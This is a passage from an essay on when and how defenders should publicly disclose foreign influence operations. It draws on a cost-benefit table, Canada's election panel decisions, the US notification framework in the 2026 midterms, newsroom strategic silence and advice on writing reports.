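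Suppose the marketing firm's forty accounts have had no breakout. If the defender publishes a report and newspapers cover it, 200,000 people will read about the operation. Of those who hear the claim about poisoned fish for the first time, 0.2% will believe it despite the debunk, and 0.1% of all readers will become suspicious enough to reject something true. The publicity also makes the sponsor 10 percentage points more likely to pay for another campaign, which would mislead 2,000 people. But other platforms will use the report to find linked accounts that would otherwise have misled 300 people.

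Now suppose a national newspaper has already printed the claim. Coverage of the defender's report will reach a million people, of whom 900,000 have heard the claim and 45,000 believe it. The report will change the minds of one in five believers. Because the firm can already show its sponsor the newspaper article, the report raises its chance of another contract by only 5 percentage points. But a firm this successful would mislead 20,000 people if it won one.

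The table compares these cases with one in which only 5,000 specialists read a technical report on the first operation. That report would raise the chance of another contract by 2 percentage points.

| People who end up wrong about the port | No breakout, wide coverage | No breakout, technical report | Already in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented or corrected (B) | 300 | 300 | 9,300 |
| Added reach (R) | 400 | 10 | 200 |
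| Reward to the operator (O) | 200 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Lost trust (T) | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Help to attackers (A) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Net benefit | −550 | +195 | +7,050 |

Whether to publish a finding about the operation with no breakout depends on the size of the report's audience. The same finding, in the first two columns, does harm as a news story and some good as a technical report. For the operation already in the news, the decision depends on whether corrections work. Publishing would do more harm than good if fewer than about one believer in 23 changed their mind.

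A defender should also compare publication with the best other option, not just with doing nothing. Privately sending the account names to other platforms, for example, would be better than the technical report if it brought 250 of the 300 benefits with almost none of the harm.

The rule's obvious weakness is that nobody knows the real numbers, though a defender can still use it to decide which number to find out first. A more serious problem is that people can be harmed without believing anything false. The Americans who received threatening emails from Iranian operators in 2020 needed to know who had sent them, even if no recipient believed a false claim about the election.

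### Canada's three decisions

Canada has published an unusually detailed account of how officials made this choice. Since 2019, a panel of five senior civil servants has decided whether to warn the public about interference during federal election campaigns. Under the original protocol, the panel would make an announcement only if one or more incidents threatened "Canada's ability to have a free and fair election". The Government of Canada's *Guidance for Panel members for the implementation of the Cabinet Directive* explains that the threshold is high so that the panel itself doesn't hinder democratic debate. An announcement would also tell voters that their election might not be fair, which some operators want them to believe.

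Most operations fall far below that threshold, so officials also needed a less prominent way to inform the public. At the start of the 2025 campaign, the government promised to update people on incidents that did not justify an announcement (Government of Canada, 2025). Officials then held five weekly briefings for journalists. The *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* describes how the panel used them in three cases.

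Accounts on the Chinese app WeChat were spreading contrasting stories about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, and getting high engagement. On April 7, officials publicly described the operation and attributed it to China. They published background information in English, French and both traditional and simplified Chinese, so that the people most likely to have seen the posts could read it.

At the same briefing, officials discussed a network of websites that was republishing Russian state media items about the election. Few people were engaging with it, so the officials described how such networks operate without directly blaming anyone for this one.

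The third case concerned Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. In December 2024, the Chinese authorities had offered a reward for his arrest. At the March 31 briefing, officials discussed how governments use the internet to intimidate people abroad, but left out the details of Tay's case to protect his privacy and avoid amplifying the campaign against him. By April 17, the panel thought enough incidents had accumulated to justify telling the public. Officials did so on April 21, a week before election day and on the last of four days of advance voting.

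The decisions about Carney and the Russian websites fit the rule well, because the panel matched the amount of detail to the engagement. Tay's case is harder because reach is a poor measure of intimidation. Online engagement stayed low, and the panel concluded that the election remained free and fair, including in Tay's district, but a threat can succeed if it frightens a candidate, a few volunteers and their relatives, even if nobody else sees it. People who voted early also did so without knowing about the campaign against Tay.

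Officials had contacted Tay's party and the platforms privately in the meantime, so the panel had not ignored the threat. But this is the government's account of its own decisions, and it can't show whether naming the Russian websites would have brought them more visitors.

The Government of Canada has since replaced the protocol with its *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, which keeps a high threshold for announcements and adds a sixth panel member from outside government. The panel had tried to add an outside member before the 2025 election but could not get every party to agree. The new panel can operate without one if the parties again fail to agree. According to the government's *Keeping Canada's Election Free and Fair*, the panel also considers whether an announcement could "support malicious actors".

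The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* lists more factors, including an incident's reach and lifespan, whether someone has already debunked the information, and how close election day is. These are sensible, but it doesn't explain how to weigh them, so two honest panels could reach different decisions about the same operation. The report published after each election at least lets outsiders criticise the choice.

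### The US framework and the 2026 midterms

In 2019, the US government adopted a formal process for deciding when to issue warnings about election cyberthreats. It aimed to make these decisions "consistent, well-informed, and unbiased" (C4ISRNET, *Here’s the new plan for election cyberthreat notifications*, 2019). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence runs a later version, described in its *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public*. Intelligence experts assess whether the information is credible, and then senior officials from several departments consider whether to issue a private or public notice. Cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies including the FBI and CIA must also decide on any public notice.

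Officials deciding whether to issue a notice consider whether it would expose intelligence sources, how specific the information is, and whether the notice is likely to make the operation less effective. The last question is close to the decision rule and allows for the possibility that exposure will help the operator. In 2024, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI* that officials had mostly chosen private notices.

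ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center also issued regular public updates before that year's election. It identified a viral video of someone apparently destroying postal ballots in Pennsylvania as a Russian fake. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* credits this openness with helping officials from both parties debunk the video quickly.

In August 2025, Haines's successor, Tulsi Gabbard, scaled back the center and moved its work to other offices. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called the center redundant and said the previous administration had used it and its predecessors to justify censorship. It cited contacts between officials and social media companies before Twitter removed a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020. Just Security disputed the broader accusation and said the center had never recommended censoring particular sources.

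Private contact between officials and platforms carries this risk, whoever is right about the center. If a platform removes a post after a private meeting, the public can't tell whether the post was a foreign fake or an embarrassing true story. That is a reason to disclose more about such contacts, and cutting back the office that published warnings doesn't make the contacts easier to check.

The framework survived, at least on paper. In May 2026, The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that intelligence officials had told congressional aides they would follow it in that year's midterms. But the government had cut about 1,000 jobs, more than a third of the workforce, at CISA, the agency that helps states protect their elections. Senator Mark Warner asked how a warning would reach local officials. *Officials see gaps in election communications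 as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation between the federal government and the states. Two days before the vote, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted a CNN report that the channels for sharing threats with election officials were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote".

Some information came out anyway in October, when Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on intelligence committees, told reporters about a classified assessment. They said that Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and that no country was trying to hack voting systems (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They may have described the assessment accurately, but voters could not read it, and both men belonged to the party that Russia was supposedly attacking.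 Republican voters therefore had a reason to discount the warning, and perhaps the reassurance about voting systems too.

The two lawmakers were also preparing for a false warning. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react if Trump alleges* (2026) reported on their plans in case the president claimed foreign interference in the midterms. Himes told reporters he could at least go on television and say that no briefing had supported the claim. This would be more convincing if voters were used to hearing from an independent office that published its warnings in a familiar form, because they would then have good reason to be suspicious of a dramatic accusation from anywhere else.

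### Strategic silence in newsrooms

Journalists face a similar choice. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips advised them to ask whether a story had spread beyond the community where it began, which she called the tipping point. Before that point, coverage mostly gives the story a larger audience. Afterwards, people will hear it anyway, and a careful article can help them understand it. The tipping point is close to what Nimmo calls breakout, though Phillips was writing mainly about far-right trolls and harassment.

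Operators can fake a tipping point. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) describes videos from the Russian operation Matryoshka that appeared before the midterms. It cites Bloomberg's finding that clips could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour before the count stopped. They had almost no likes or reposts. An editor fooled by the view counts might have given the videos their first real audience by covering them.

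Joan Donovan and danah boyd's *Stop the Presses?* (2019) defines strategic silence as using editorial discretion for the public good, and discusses past news coverage of suicide and white supremacist violence. Under suicide-reporting guidelines, journalists should leave out details of the method, because some readers may imitate it, but they don't have to ignore every suicide. A journalist can similarly report that an influence operation exists without reproducing its most effective video.

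Newsrooms can't keep a story quiet if a platform recommends it to millions of people, so Donovan and boyd argued for "strategic amplification", in which both platforms and editors take responsibility for what they spread. That addresses one weakness of silence, but someone still has to decide what the public should hear. Editors who refuse to cover an operation may deny it attention, or they may repeat the mistake US officials made in 2016.

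### Between silence and full publication

Notifying victims is usually the easiest choice to justify. People need to know how an operator has misused their name, face or voter record and what to do about it, and telling them gives the operator little or no publicity. The defender should normally tell them before publishing anything, so they don't learn about it from a journalist. Victims may also have good reasons to want privacy, as the Canadian panel recognised in Tay's case.

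Sharing a finding privately works quickly when the recipient can act on it. A platform can remove accounts, and a laboratory can search its records for the same operator. But the recipient may not be safe to tell. Canadian officials met twice with Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, about the operations against Carney and Tay. Tencent could act on the accounts, but it might also have learned what Canada could detect. Officials could limit this risk by handing over account names without explaining how they found them.

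Delay makes sense if investigators are still mapping a network or a platform needs time to remove it. But there will always be another reason to wait, especially during an election campaign. A defender can guard against this by setting a publication date at the start and requiring a specific reason to postpone it. Information released after an election can help people hold officials to account, but it comes too late to inform their votes.

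A laboratory can cover small operations in an aggregate report. If it stops 20 operations that reached almost nobody, it can publish their number, their typical reach and the techniques they had in common. No operator then gets its own headline, but outsiders will find it harder to check any one case. The laboratory could reduce that problem by giving the full evidence to a few independent researchers.

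Redaction is better suited to an important case with one dangerous detail. A laboratory can describe what an operator did and leave out how it caught them. It should also say what kind of information is missing and whether its conclusion depends on that information, as METR did in its review of Anthropic.

These options work well together. For the port operation with no breakout, the defender could send the account names to other platforms at once, tell a local anglers' club that the accounts had been using its logo, and include the case in a year-end report. If a newspaper printed the claim in the meantime, the defender could publish immediately.

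### How to write the report

A report should state the operation's reach first, in the title if possible. Many people read only the title, and journalists often write their headlines from it, so most readers will miss a note on the last page that nobody shared the posts. Reach should include signs of real engagement as well as views, because operators can buy views.

A published finding should not contain live links to the operation's websites, because links can raise a site in search results. Investigators still need the addresses, so the defender can print them as plain text with the dots in brackets, or link to archived copies.

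Defenders should give an operation a dull or faintly ridiculous name. "Doppelganger" sounds like the title of a thriller, and the Social Design Agency used it in the first sentence of its promotional video. OpenAI's "Bogus Bylines" describes what the operators did and would look much worse in advertising. Defenders also need to agree on a name, because readers can mistake one operation with several names for several operations. Once a flattering name is established, it may be better to keep it than to add another.

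The defender should give evidence that others can check, and should keep it separate from inference. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence of responsibility into three types. Technical evidence includes web addresses and payment records, behavioural evidence covers the methods that operators use, and contextual evidence covers the messages and the political situation. A reader who knows that an attribution rests mostly on the messages can treat it more cautiously, since unconnected people can repeat the same story.

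The defender should name the culprit only as precisely as the evidence allows. Evidence that people in a country ran an operation doesn't show that the country's government ordered it. Smith and colleagues recommend standard terms such as "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated" for different degrees of government involvement. These terms would help experts, but a newspaper may replace all three with "Russian". Newspapers are more likely to keep a plain sentence about what investigators don't know. The report should also describe the method and its weaknesses, as Jackson and colleagues advise, so that other researchers can find mistakes before officials act on them.

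The report should present an operator's claims as claims everywhere, including in captions and summaries. "The firm said it had reached 10 million people" is accurate, but a journalist who copies a chart labelled "10 million people reached" repeats the firm's claim as fact. A figure that the defender can't verify and readers don't need is better left out.

A report on the port operation could begin like this:

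> Forty fake accounts that opposed the container port reached about 2,000 people on X. Investigators found no sign that anyone outside the operation shared their posts. A marketing firm ran the accounts, but investigators do not know who paid it. The finding is not evidence against local residents who oppose the port.

It would make a dull news story, which is appropriate for an operation that achieved so little. It would also give the firm almost nothing to show its sponsor and the port's developer no excuse to dismiss the anglers.

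### The Lund recommendations and some objections

Pamment and Tsurtsumia, the Lund University researchers who studied the Social Design Agency's leaked files, found that the firm exploited countermeasures. This implies that before publicising an operator, defenders should assess what it can do and how it might use their response.

Both researchers then worked with Smith and colleagues on the 2026 attribution report, which makes more specific recommendations. Defenders should state how confident they are and where their evidence has gaps. Governments, platforms and independent researchers should cooperate more closely and set up secure ways to share commercial and classified data. They should also analyse networks, methods and stories more systematically, so that their conclusions can withstand legal challenges. Smith and colleagues expect organisations linked to Russia's influence apparatus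 to bring more lawsuits over sanctions and removed accounts.

One objection is that defenders could give operators too much control over which findings defenders publish. The Social Design Agency boasted about almost everything, so defenders who avoided any action it might present as a success could do almost nothing. Defenders should judge an exposure more by its consequences, such as whether the operator loses its accounts, money or contract, than by what the operator says about it.

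Higher standards of evidence may also stop the people with the fewest resources from publishing. A newsroom of five won't get access to classified intelligence, and platforms restricted outside researchers' access to their data in 2024 and 2025. Smith and colleagues accept that investigators can build a credible case without identifying the exact organisation responsible. A small newsroom could therefore publish good evidence that a set of accounts is fake without saying who runs them. Readers would learn what they most need to know, and the newsroom would be less likely to face a lawsuit it couldn't afford.

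Openness also conflicts with the need to keep detection methods secret. Giving the sensitive evidence to independent reviewers is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the public trusts the reviewers. In Romania, even complete intelligence files might not have persuaded Georgescu's supporters if only officials who wanted him to lose had been allowed to read them.
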